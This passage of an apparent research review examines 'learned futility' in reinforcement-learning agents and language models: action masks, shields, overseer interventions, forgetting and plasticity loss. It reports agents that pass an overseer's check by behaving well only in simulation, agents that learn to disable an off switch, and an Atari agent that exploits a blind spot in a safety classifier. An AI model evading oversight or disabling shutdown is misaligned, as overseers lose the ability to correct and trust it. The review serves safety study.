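where r_max is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step it has to wait. Below that probability, the bonus outweighs even the largest possible disadvantage of the action. With the settings used in the experiments, however, this guarantee is worthless. For β = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, the floor is e^(−10,000), a decimal point followed by more than 4,300 zeros. The probability may settle far above this worst case, but the theorem doesn't ensure it.

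### Suppression and recovery in Craftax

Craftax is a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors. To descend, an agent must stand on a ladder after killing at least eight monsters on that floor. Otherwise, trying to descend does nothing and brings neither reward nor penalty, so an agent that stops trying shows learned futility in the strict sense. In MiniHack, by contrast, a useless attempt brings a penalty of 0.01 by default.

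The agents trained for a billion frames with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method. Their probability of descending on a usable ladder started at 1/43, or about 0.023, and fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. Those two figures fit either an exponential decline or a slower one. The probability then stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million frames. It recovered only once the agents were reaching usable ladders often enough to learn that descending led to reward. In MiniHack, the probability that an agent next to a closed door would open it fell from about 0.09 to below 0.001.

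The suppression hurt performance but was temporary. With the best of three network designs, the agents finished training with a score of 43.9 in Craftax, compared with 45.6 for agents that had trained with an action mask and never developed the suppression.

In further runs, the network also learned to predict which actions were valid. The probability of descending fell below 0.001 within 100 million frames, then jumped above 0.1 between about 125 and 150 million frames. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the jump to a change in the network's features, because the correlation between usable ladders and other places fell from about 0.75 to 0.3 at the same time. This explanation may be right, but a policy gradient learner's recovery at the locked door also accelerates without any such change.

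The 100 million frames are a poor guide to how long an agent would take to start using an unlocked door. A ladder looks different from bare floor, so the network can learn to descend only where there is a ladder. The unlocked door looks exactly as it did when it was locked, so the network can't tell that anything has changed. On the other hand, descending still fails almost everywhere in Craftax, and each failure pushes the agent's preference for it back down, whereas trying the door stops failing once someone unlocks it.

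Craftax's ladders are much closer to locks. A ladder doesn't work until eight monsters on its floor are dead, so an agent can stand on the same ladder before and after it opens. Zabounidis and colleagues combine all usable ladders in their measurements, so their figures can't show whether agents that have just failed on a ladder try it again once it opens.

### Changing the rules partway through

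Other researchers have built environments whose rules change while the agent is learning. *NovGrid* (2022) introduced a grid world in which the change comes at a moment the agent cannot foresee. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) tested a change there that closely resembles unlocking a door. Lava destroys the agent at first but later becomes harmless, which opens a shorter path to the goal. The comparison agents, one of which uses PPO, cannot detect the change, so the experimenters leave their learning on afterwards.

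*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a version in which, before the change, stepping on the lava incurs a penalty of 1 and ends the episode. An agent can discover that the lava has become safe only by stepping on it. This makes it a good test of whether an agent retries an action, but the agent stayed off the lava because of a penalty. Penalties can slow recovery considerably, as they did for the value learner at the locked door. An experimenter could test learned futility with almost the same design by replacing the lava with a wall that later lets the agent through.

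### What an agent learns behind a mask

An agent behind an action mask looks as well behaved as one that has learned to avoid the forbidden actions. Their behavior differs once someone removes the mask.

In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) used a mask that blocked invalid actions while they trained agents to harvest resources in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. At each step, the agent picks a square on the map and gives an order to the unit there. Usually only two squares hold a unit it can command, out of 16 squares on the smallest map and 576 on the largest. With the mask still on after training, the agents scored 40 on every map. Without it, they scored between 17 and 34 and picked an invalid square about 64 to 165 times per episode, out of at most 200 steps.

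Huang and Ontañón also trained agents without a mask, some with a penalty for invalid choices and some without. The table compares the four treatments. Its counts also include orders to units that were busy or belonged to someone else.

| Treatment | Score, smallest map | Invalid choices per episode | Score, largest map | Invalid choices per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask in training and in the test | 40.0 | none | 40.0 | none |
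| Mask in training only | 33.5 | 81 | 17.4 | 151 |
| No mask, no penalty | 30.3 | 5 | 0.5 | 199 |
| No mask, penalty of 1 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 50 |

The agents with no mask and no penalty had to learn from futility alone. On the smallest map they found plenty of reward and cut their invalid choices to about 5 per episode. On the largest map they found almost no reward, so invalid choices looked no worse than the rest, and nearly every choice they made was invalid. An agent in the hallway would likewise keep trying the locked door if the detour gave no reward. On the smallest map, the penalty of 1 eliminated invalid choices, but the agents trained with it got no reward, apparently because the penalty also discouraged exploration.

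Huang and Ontañón concluded that agents trained behind a mask still behave somewhat usefully without it. That conclusion is fair, since on the largest map an agent choosing squares at random would pick a valid one about once in 290 steps, and these agents did so about once in four. Training had made the rewarded choices more likely, so the agents had some preference for valid squares. But it had never made an invalid square less likely in response to a failure. On the smallest map, the masked agents made about 16 times as many invalid choices as agents that had been free to make them during training.

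Zabounidis and colleagues found a more severe collapse. Their masked agents scored between 30 and 46 in Craftax with the mask and −0.9 without it, the score for losing nine points of health and achieving nothing. In MiniHack, scores fell from about 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3. These figures need some caution because the paper lists them under a heading for network-predicted masks, but these agents had no trained predictor, so it isn't clear what filter was in place. The action probabilities are easier to interpret. A masked agent's network still gave descending a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 where it was useless, and only the mask kept the agent from trying it.

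Developers also use masks, called shields, to keep agents away from dangerous actions. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the experimenters regularly ran their agents for 1,000 games with the shield switched off. Agents that had trained without a shield avoided safety violations better than agents that had trained with one, even when the shielded agents lost 100 points of reward for every blocked action. This may be because the shield penalized actions that might lead to an accident some time later, which made it harder for the agent to learn what the actual danger was.

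Preventing an action doesn't teach an agent to avoid it, and an agent not taking an action while it is masked is no evidence of what the agent would do without the mask. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that an agent relies too much on its shield for developers to switch it off suddenly. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that gradually falls to zero, so that the agent takes some of the forbidden actions and receives the penalties. This could teach avoidance, but only by allowing actions the shield was meant to stop, so it suits cases where a few violations are tolerable.

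### When an overseer replaces the action

An overseer can also let the agent choose freely and then carry out a different action. The agent's learning then depends partly on whether the training data records the action it chose or the one carried out.

Suppose an overseer in the hallway steers the agent to the detour every time it chooses the door. If the training data record the detour and its reward of 0.5, the agent learns only about the detour. An agent that started with a high estimate for the door would keep choosing it forever, and the overseer would have to intervene every time. If the data record the agent's original choice, its estimate for the door moves to 0.5. If the overseer instead ended the episode without a reward and the data recorded the door, the estimate would sink to 0, as it does when the door is locked, and only in this case would the intervention produce learned futility.

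The learning algorithm matters as well. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, compared four algorithms in cases where the agent learns from the action actually carried out:

- Q-learning values an action by its reward plus the value of the best action available next. It assumes that the agent will be free to take that next action, so it ignores the overseer entirely.
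- Virtual Sarsa replaces the best next action with one drawn from the agent's own policy. It ignores the overseer too.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that was really carried out. It takes later interventions into account but not the one affecting the current choice.
- Evolution strategies try out many variants of the whole policy and favour those that earn the most reward, so they adapt to every effect of the overseer.

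In the main experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but one time in ten it gets the opposite of what it chose. It receives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality for completing the task properly, and 1 in simulation and 3 in reality for exploiting a flaw in the reward. Whenever the agent enters the real task, an overseer first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the overseer aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3. The table gives the policies the agents learned, which were the same in all 100 runs of each algorithm. The average rewards follow from the rules of the environment.

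| Algorithm | Task it chooses | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit, but the overseer aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit, but the overseer aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete properly | Exploit | 2.7 |

None of the four algorithms learned not to exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit it and lost 3 each time. If the overseer left, their next attempt would succeed. Empirical Sarsa came closest to learned futility, because it avoided the real task after doing badly there. But it still tried to exploit the flaw whenever it landed in that task by chance. If the overseer left and the agent kept learning, those visits would start to yield 3, and the agent would soon choose the real task. Evolution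 strategies passed the overseer's check by behaving well only in simulation.

Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four algorithms for safety, despite their poor scores, because their repeated attempts show the overseer that the reward has a flaw. An agent that learns to stop trying gives no such warning. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa also left an off switch alone in one of the grids that Leike and colleagues designed, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable it. But ignoring interference has a drawback. In another of these grids, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward and then makes many of the agent's later moves random. Only Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it.

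### Avoidance that fades when nothing changes

If an agent keeps a separate estimate for every action, its estimate for the locked door stays at 0 until it tries the door again. In a neural network, the estimate can change without another attempt, because updates for other situations also change the weights that the avoidance depends on.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports this from a test of a safety scheme on Atari games. For the first four and a half hours of training, a human watched the agent and blocked any action that would lead to an outcome the researchers had defined as catastrophic. A classifier trained on the human's decisions then took over. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, which does no harm in the ordinary game. The agent received a penalty for each blocked attempt.

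The agent mastered Pong and mostly stayed away from the bottom, but it never completely stopped trying to go there. The probability its network assigned to a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues switched learning on or off and changed how the agent picked its actions. The table shows the average number of attempted catastrophes per episode.

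| How the agent picks actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Random choice can't be the main cause, since removing it made attempts more frequent while the agent was still learning. The rate reached zero only when the agent had stopped learning and always took its most probable action. Saunders and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from examples that it no longer sees. An agent that stays away from the bottom of the screen stops producing examples of what happens there. Its avoidance slowly weakens until it tries again, gets another penalty and relearns to stay away.

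An agent can therefore retry an action even if its developers have switched off deliberate exploration. In Pong, the classifier blocked each new attempt. If the classifier had been removed, the next attempt would have succeeded, and the agent would have had no new failure to teach it to avoid the action again.

In Road Runner, the agent found a way around the block. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, which agents sometimes do on purpose because repeating that level earns more points than struggling with the next one. An early version of the classifier kept deaths rare until, after 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could wait to be killed in the top right corner of the screen, which the classifier did not recognize as dangerous. Its death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Being blocked and penalized many times had not taught the agent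 to avoid dying in general. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting the classifier's training labels and retrained it, the average death rate fell by a factor of 20.

Rare attempts also take longer to study. Early in the Pong experiment, about one observation in 166 involved a catastrophe, and the human needed about four hours to label 120 examples. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, the ratio was about one in 100,000. Saunders and colleagues calculated that collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days.

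*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) reports the same kind of forgetting in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. A DQN learns from a store of recent experiences in which new ones replace the oldest, so an agent that avoids a danger for long enough loses every record of it.

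In the simplest test, the agent stands on a hill and earns more reward the higher it climbs, but falls off if it goes too far. The solution is to climb when low and step back when near the edge. The DQN learned this quickly and stopped falling. With further training, it drifted into always moving uphill and began to fall again. In Cart-Pole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, DQNs kept failing and settled at a constant failure rate.

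Lipton and colleagues added a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is near. It learns from a separate store of dangerous moments, which the agent never discards. The agent subtracts a multiple of the predicted danger from the value of its actions. On the hill, every agent with this network stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying old catastrophes to the DQN more often did not help. The method was less consistent on Atari games. In Seaquest, it raised the agents' scores but left their rate of lost lives about the same.

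A permanent memory of failures could presumably make learned futility last longer too, but the agent would also keep avoiding the action after the obstacle was gone. Lipton and colleagues proved that their method loses little reward if the best policy rarely needs to go near the danger. That condition no longer holds once the best route runs through the formerly dangerous place.

Later work also finds that agents can perform well and still make harmful mistakes. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward in a grid with lava but kept committing safety violations throughout training. Unlike the Pong experiment, this one didn't separate violations caused by forgetting from those caused by exploration or chance.

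All three studies concern dangerous or penalized actions, so they bear on learned futility only indirectly. But this kind of forgetting doesn't depend on a penalty. A network can also forget that a door is locked if it no longer encounters failed attempts to open it. It may even forget this more easily, because its estimate for the door only has to drift from 0 to above 0.5 before the agent tries it again, while the estimate for a heavily penalized action would have to rise much further. None of these experiments measured this.

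### Passivity as a fault to repair

People who build agents usually regard learned passivity as a defect. *The Agency Circuit* (Shahid, 2026) compares it to learned helplessness in animals and proposes a module that detects it and forces the agent to move. The test environment is a 20-by-20 grid with a 5-by-5 trap in the centre. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 0.01 for an ordinary step and a penalty of 1 for bumping into a wall. The penalty for any action inside the trap is 0.1 in the paper's text but 2 in one of its figures.

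The module contains a network that uses the agent's last 50 steps to predict how much punishment the next 20 will bring, expressed as a helplessness score between 0 and 1. The module intervenes when the score exceeds 0.8, the agent is inside the trap and at least ten steps have passed since the last intervention. It replaces the agent's chosen action with a random move up, down, left or right. Each intervention lowers the score for a while so that the agent's ordinary policy can take over again.

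An ordinary DQN and a DQN with a curiosity bonus almost never reached the goal. Once in the trap, both stayed there for nearly all of the 500-step episode. The DQN with the added module learned to get out quickly and reached the goal in most episodes. Shahid then froze the trained policies and changed the trap. In one version, 90 per cent of moves inside it failed. In another, any action inside it sent the agent back to the start. The agent with the module still succeeded often, and the other two never did.

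The ordinary agents probably had not learned futility in the sense that matters for the locked door. Moves inside the original trap worked, and a few steps in any one direction would have taken the agent out. At the lower penalty, staying for 500 steps reduced the total reward by 50, while 500 ordinary steps outside would have reduced it by only 5. The agents stayed because they had failed to learn that leaving was better, not because moving had never worked.

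It is also unclear why the module succeeded. The designer told it where the trap was, and its intervention is an ordinary random move. Shahid didn't compare it with an agent that makes more random moves inside the trap, so the helplessness score may contribute little. Success with the trap that returns agents to the start is especially hard to explain as a general ability to escape, because no move inside that trap can lead out toward the goal. An agent that succeeded must eventually have gone around it.

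Still, the module is a working example of forced exploration. A similar module in the locked hallway would make the agent try the handle again whenever its recent rewards were poor, so it would discover an unlocked door much sooner. The module would also make the agent retry a file it had given up trying to read. Shahid's version can force only four harmless moves in a region the designer has marked out. In a larger system, the designer would have to decide which abandoned actions the module may revive, and the agent's record of failures wouldn't help with that choice.

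## Primacy bias and loss of plasticity

In the hallway, the agent learned something from every trip through the unlocked door. A neural network that has already trained for a long time may learn much less, or nothing, from each success. So an agent may fail to take up a newly useful action because it doesn't try it, or because it tries it and can't learn from the result.

Two overlapping bodies of research, on primacy bias and plasticity loss, deal with the inability to learn. Primacy bias is the excessive influence of a learner's earliest experience on its later learning. Plasticity loss is the decline in a network's ability to learn from new data during training. Researchers study both because they hurt performance. None of the studies below was designed to test learned futility, though one happened to include a game in which actions that are useless at first become necessary partway through.

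### Too much training on too little experience

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. Their algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), saves the agent's experience in a replay buffer and draws on it repeatedly, so early experiences can influence many more updates than recent ones. SAC normally makes one update per step. In a condition called "heavy priming", the agent collected 100 data points and made 100,000 updates on them before normal training resumed. The agent still had not recovered almost a million steps later.

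Nobody would choose this training setup in practice, but the agent also performed poorly in a milder version with nine updates per step. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with the same algorithm and new random weights. The new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance, so the first agent had collected the experience it needed but could not learn from it.

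They found the same thing in a task where a cart has to swing up a pole and rewards are rare. One agent made no progress even though its replay buffer showed that it had reached the goal in about 2 per cent of its attempts. Without checking the buffer, an observer might have concluded that the agent never found the solution. The equivalent in the hallway would be an agent that regularly gets through the unlocked door and collects its reward of 1 but still prefers the detour.

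### Resetting the network but keeping its experience

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues propose periodically resetting the last few layers of the network to fresh random weights while keeping the replay buffer. They tested this on three algorithms. In SPR, which plays Atari games, they reset the final layer every 20,000 steps. In DrQ, which controls simulated robots from camera images, they reset the last three of seven layers every 200,000 steps, and in SAC they reset the entire networks at the same interval. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, and the Atari scores use a different scale from the others.

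| Algorithm | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | Robot control from sensor readings | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Robot control from images | 569 | 762 |

Performance dropped after each reset but recovered quickly, because the agent could relearn from its buffer. Emptying the buffer as well seriously hurt performance. Resets helped most when agents made many updates per step. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's performance. In some tasks, such as making a two-legged "cheetah" run, the agent already succeeded without resets, and adding them brought no major benefit.

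This study did not test resets on an agent that had learned to avoid a locked door, but the result would probably depend on what the replay buffer contains. A reset erases the avoidance along with everything else in the reset layers. If the buffer contains only failures from when the door was locked, the new layers will presumably learn the same avoidance again, but if it contains even a few successes, they may learn to use the door.

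A higher score after a reset doesn't prove that the agent had been unable to learn. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that resets may also help exploration by abruptly changing which actions the agent rates highly. They also report that later research has moved away from early overfitting as the explanation and toward measurable faults inside the network. The damage from heavy priming isn't inevitable either, since agents that rescale the features in their value network to a limited length can still match unprimed agents.

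### What goes wrong inside the network

Klein and colleagues define plasticity loss by comparing an old network with a new one. Both train on the same new task with the same method, and then

plasticity loss = final error of the old network − final error of the new network

A positive result means that the old network would have performed better without its earlier training. The survey describes several faults that tend to accompany this problem.

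The easiest to follow is the inactive unit. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs to get a number z and output z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit has inputs x, input weights v and an output weight w, and the network's prediction turns out to be too low by δ. Apart from constant factors, the learning rule makes these changes:

w ← w + α × δ × max(0, z)

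v ← v + α × δ × w × x if z is positive, and no change otherwise

If z is negative in every situation the agent meets, neither weight ever changes, however wrong the prediction was. Suppose the network's estimate for the door depends entirely on such units. If someone forces the agent through the unlocked door and it receives 1 where it expected 0, its estimate does not change. Real networks usually have a constant term in the last layer that can still change, but changing it shifts the estimate by the same amount in every situation.

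Growing weights are another common fault. Large weights can push units into ranges where they respond poorly to changes in their input. They also tend to accompany unstable updates. The network's features can also collapse, so that different situations produce nearly the same features. Such a network has trouble learning that a door is worth trying in one place without learning the same about other places.

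Researchers do not know which of these faults cause plasticity loss and which are symptoms. Klein and colleagues say the field has mostly found correlations and that nobody can yet predict which environments will produce severe plasticity loss.

### Agents that move between games

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed these faults in Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. The agent played five Atari games in rotation, 20 million frames at a time, and kept its weights and replay buffer throughout. It did fairly well on its first visit to each game, but in most games it learned more slowly and reached lower scores on later visits. In some it eventually stopped improving.

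By the agent's tenth visit to the game Alien, its weights were changing only 20 per cent as much as on the first, even though its prediction errors had grown. For an agent that played only Alien, the figure was 75 per cent. In the later layers of the network of the agent that rotated between games, fewer than 1 per cent of units still produced a nonzero output. Some of these experiments took 50 days, so Abbas and colleagues averaged only five runs and describe the results as a demonstration that such failures can happen.

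To fix this, they gave each unit a partner that responds when z is negative, so one of the two is almost always active. With this change, the agent learned about as well on later visits as on the first, or better.

Abbas and colleagues also rotated the agent through different modes of a single game, which is closer to unlocking a door because most of the game stays the same. In Breakout, where the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball, its performance declined most in modes that give the player more control, including one that adds actions for catching and releasing the ball. But in Freeway, the agent recovered faster on later visits and exceeded its earlier scores, and in Space Invaders it had trouble in only one mode. The paper doesn't report how often the agent tried to catch the ball, so the Breakout decline could come from the agent not trying, not learning, or both.

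Even as the agent lost its ability to learn, it had forgotten how to play each game by the time it returned to it, and the remedy did not change this. A developer therefore can't assume that a network that learns poorly will retain the avoidance it learned earlier.

Rainbow learns from a replay buffer, whereas PPO, which trained the Craftax agents that stopped using ladders, learns only from recent experience. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested PPO agents on small grids where blue jewels gave a reward of 1 and red jewels a penalty of 1. The agents trained for ten rounds of 100 grids each. In one version, although every round used new grids of the same kind, agents that kept their weights between rounds did worse in later rounds than agents that started each round with newly initialized weights.

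Some of the best-known remedies failed here. Resetting the final layer did not solve the problem in any version of the experiment. More successful methods made small corrections throughout training. One of them, soft shrink and perturb, changes every weight θ slightly after each update:

θ ← (1 − β) × θ + β × (a fresh random weight)

Juliani and Ash set β to one millionth. At that rate, anything that current experience does not reinforce shrinks by half in about 690,000 updates. This presumably includes the agent's avoidance of an action it no longer tries, so a method that preserves the ability to learn may also make learned futility fade.

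They also tested this method in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must find keys, open locked doors and cross several rooms before earning much reward. All the agents received a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. Those that also used soft shrink and perturb earned more reward, so the bonus alone had not been enough for agents to earn as much as they could.

### When almost nothing earns a reward

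Learned futility starts with unrewarded attempts, so the closest case in this research is environments with very few rewards. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) measured how well networks could still tell situations apart in such environments. They fed 5,000 game states into a network, put the resulting features into a matrix, and counted the matrix's singular values above a small threshold. This count, which they call the feature rank, is roughly the number of independent ways in which the features vary.

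The feature rank stayed relatively high in Pong, where points are frequent. In Montezuma's Revenge, it declined in several types of agent and in some cases collapsed. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes such a network as overfitting to a prediction of zero. If every attempt so far has earned nothing, a network can predict its rewards perfectly by outputting zero everywhere, without representing how situations differ.

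Two networks that both predict zero can differ greatly in how easily they change. Lyle and colleagues compare a network whose last-layer weights are zero with one whose hidden units are all stuck at zero. The first still has useful features, so a single reward can start to change its predictions. The second may hardly respond. Someone who saw only the agents' behavior or value estimates could not tell which agent's avoidance would end after one success.

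Even a collapse can be temporary. In a version of Pong with fewer rewards, one agent's features happened to collapse early in training. The agent made no progress until they recovered, and then it learned the game.

Lyle and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by adding ten extra outputs to the network and training them to keep reproducing a scaled-up version of their initial values. An ordinary Double DQN, which explores only by taking occasional random actions, never earned any reward in Montezuma's Revenge. With the extra outputs, it overtook the standard Rainbow agent in the last 40 million frames, although Rainbow explores in a more sophisticated way. Random actions were therefore enough to find some reward, but the network had to be able to learn from it.

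These agents learned futility somewhat differently from the locked-door agent, which avoids the door because the detour earns a reward. That steady reward also gives its network something to predict. Lyle and colleagues found that frequent rewards kept feature rank high, though networks in such games still became modestly worse at learning random new targets. Larger networks also declined less. The conditions that teach an agent to avoid one action may therefore partly protect its ability to unlearn that avoidance.

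### Telling the two failures apart

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, designed an intervention that improves a network's ability to learn without immediately changing what the agent does. At a chosen moment, they freeze the last layers of the network and add two identical sets of new random layers, one with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign:

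prediction = old layers (frozen) + new layers (learning) − copy of the new layers (frozen)

At first the two new sets cancel out exactly, so the agent's estimates and retry rate don't change. If its performance then rises above that of an identical agent without the injection, the likely reason is that the old network had been learning poorly. A reset gives less clear evidence of this because it changes the agent's behavior at once.

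They tested Double DQN agents on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each, with injections after 25, 50 or 100 million frames. In Phoenix, where the ordinary agent had stopped improving, the injection doubled its final score. They informally judged that the injection clearly helped in 12 games, helped a little in 18, made no real difference in 24 and did harm in 3.

Assault, one of those last three, most resembles the locked door example. The player controls a ship, and shooting left or right is useless at first because all enemies appear above it. At a score of about 2,800, enemies also start to arrive from the sides, and the agent needs the actions it had learned to ignore. The agent's score stalled at about this point, and injecting plasticity did not raise it further. Nikishin and colleagues concluded that the agent was failing to explore.

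That is probably right, but the evidence is indirect. They identified the change in the game from a video of a skilled player and did not report how often their agent shot sideways or what happened if someone forced it to. Double DQN normally takes some random actions, so the agent presumably did shoot sideways sometimes. It may have needed several well-timed shots in a row before it gained anything from them. Unlike in the hallway, the agent can also see that something has changed.

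Although a successful injection is good evidence of plasticity loss, a failed one does not rule it out. In this study, the injection replaced only the last two of five layers, so it might not repair faults in earlier layers. It made no real difference in Montezuma's Revenge, where the method of Lyle and colleagues helped by acting on the whole network. Juliani and Ash found that injection did worse than no remedy in their PPO agents, even though those agents were clearly losing plasticity.

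An experimenter could combine several tests on an agent that still avoids a door some time after it was unlocked. The table lists the expected results if only one of the two problems is present.

| Test | The agent does not try the door | The agent cannot learn from the result |
|---|---|---|
| Search its stored experience | Few or no successes | A number of successes |
| Force it through the door repeatedly | It starts to choose the door | It goes back to the detour |
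| Train a new network on its stored experience | The new network avoids the door too | The new network chooses the door |
| Inject plasticity | No change | It starts to choose the door, if the fault is in the last layers |

### Language models

Evidence about large language models is scarcer and less direct. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports plasticity loss in GPT-style models trained on text. Larger models keep their plasticity for longer, but the delay grows more slowly than the number of parameters. The loss appeared even when the training data was a fixed mixture of languages, and the paper tentatively predicts that it will eventually affect standard language models. These models learned to predict text and received no rewards, so the result doesn't show how a language model would respond if an action that had always failed began to earn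 rewards.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. It found that this training can reduce the number of problems a model can solve, because learning from some problems makes the model worse at others. The model learns from its own attempts, so the problems it can already solve at the start receive a disproportionate share of the reinforcement.

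This resembles primacy bias, since early successes have a lasting influence on what the model learns. But the paper attributes the losses to interference between problems and mentions plasticity loss only as related work. Its finding is closer to exploration collapse, in which a policy narrows until it almost never tries alternatives.

Neither paper compares how quickly a model learns from a newly successful action before and after reward training. An experimenter could make this comparison by training both versions of the model on the same successful attempts and counting the updates each needs before it uses the action regularly. Because the experimenter supplies the attempts, a difference in the counts could not come from one version trying the action less often.

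### Could a poor learner be a safer one?

The best argument for relying on plasticity loss is that it would fix a weakness of learned futility. The value learner that never explores avoids the door completely, but a single accidental success can be enough to end this avoidance. If its network barely responded to success, such an accident would have much less effect. The heavily primed robot shows how persistent this unresponsiveness can be, at least in an extreme case.

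If plasticity loss reduced the policy gradient learner's step size from 0.1 to 0.01 in the hallway example, developers would have ten times as long to notice that the door is open. Suppose the agent is trying the door on 1 visit in 1,000 when somebody unlocks it. It would need about 101,000 visits to become as likely to take the door as the detour, compared with 10,100 at the original step size.

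However, the agent still makes its first attempt after about 1,000 visits on average, and that attempt succeeds. It goes through the door about 790 times before it reaches even odds of doing so, compared with about 80 times for the faster learner. An agent that could not learn at all would never come to prefer the door, but it would still go through on 1 visit in 1,000 for as long as it kept running. That may be acceptable if the danger is a lasting habit, but it offers little protection if the agent can do serious harm by reading one confidential file.

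Plasticity loss also affects learning beyond the dangerous action. Rainbow became worse at learning whole games, including everything its developers wanted it to learn. Plasticity loss could also hinder later safety training, because a network that responds poorly to a reward for opening the door may respond just as poorly to a penalty for it.

Developers also have good reason to fix the problem, because resets, normalization and similar methods can raise an agent's scores. A developer who adds one to improve performance may not consider which behaviors the agent avoids only because of the fault. The agent that had to swing up a pole failed to learn from its occasional successes until researchers added resets to its training. The same algorithm then learned a nearly perfect policy. An agent with a few successful break-ins in its replay buffer might likewise start to repeat them after a routine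 improvement to its training.

A developer who only wants an agent to stop learning from its successes can freeze its weights. Freezing has the same limitation as plasticity loss, since the agent keeps trying the door at its old rate. But it stops learning completely and at a known time, and the developer can reverse it when the agent needs to learn something new.

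## Language models that rarely try the action that now works

Developers who train a language model with rewards usually have it attempt the same problem, such as a mathematics question or a game, several times and then compare the results. A program checks each attempt and typically gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A model that has almost stopped trying some behaviour can go on avoiding it long after it would have started to work, because the model receives no reward for attempts it doesn't make.

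### Learning from a group of attempts

A standard method of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the others in its group. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives the score of attempt i, called its advantage, as

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / (σ + ε)

R_i is the attempt's reward, R̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in that attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The policy gradient learner in the hallway used the same comparison, except that its R̄ was an average of its own past rewards.

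Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.125, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts. The same happens if all eight succeed.

As in the hallway where the detour also earns no reward, a model trained with GRPO can't learn that an action is futile unless some attempts in the group succeed another way. If some attempts finish a task without trying to read a locked file, the others get negative advantages and the model tries to read the file less often.

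The same rule later slows the model's return to the action. Once the file can be opened, the model learns this only from a group in which at least one attempt reads it and succeeds. If each attempt has a chance q of doing so, a group of N attempts contains no such success with probability (1 − q)^N. Zhou (2026) calculates in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that, with eight attempts per group, 43 per cent of groups contain no success when q is 10 per cent, and 92 per cent contain none when q is 1 per cent.

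In the meantime, training on easier problems can make the rare success even less likely, because the model uses the same weights for all the problems. Similarly, failures elsewhere had made the Craftax agents less likely to descend by the time they reached a usable ladder. When a rare correct answer disappears before training has reinforced it often enough, Zhou calls it an absence-of-evidence failure.

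### Exploration collapse

Researchers usually track exploration collapse, the narrowing of a policy until it almost never tries alternatives, by measuring entropy. For a single choice this is

H = −(sum of p × ln p over all options)

where p is the probability of each option. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69. If one token has a probability of 99 per cent, the entropy falls to 0.056, and if the model is certain, it is zero. For a language model, researchers average this over all the tokens it generates.

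Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. Without countermeasures, entropy fell steeply at the start and then kept declining toward zero. On average, 73 per cent of the decline and 76 per cent of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The relation between the two was regular enough to fit with the formula

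performance = −a × e^H + b

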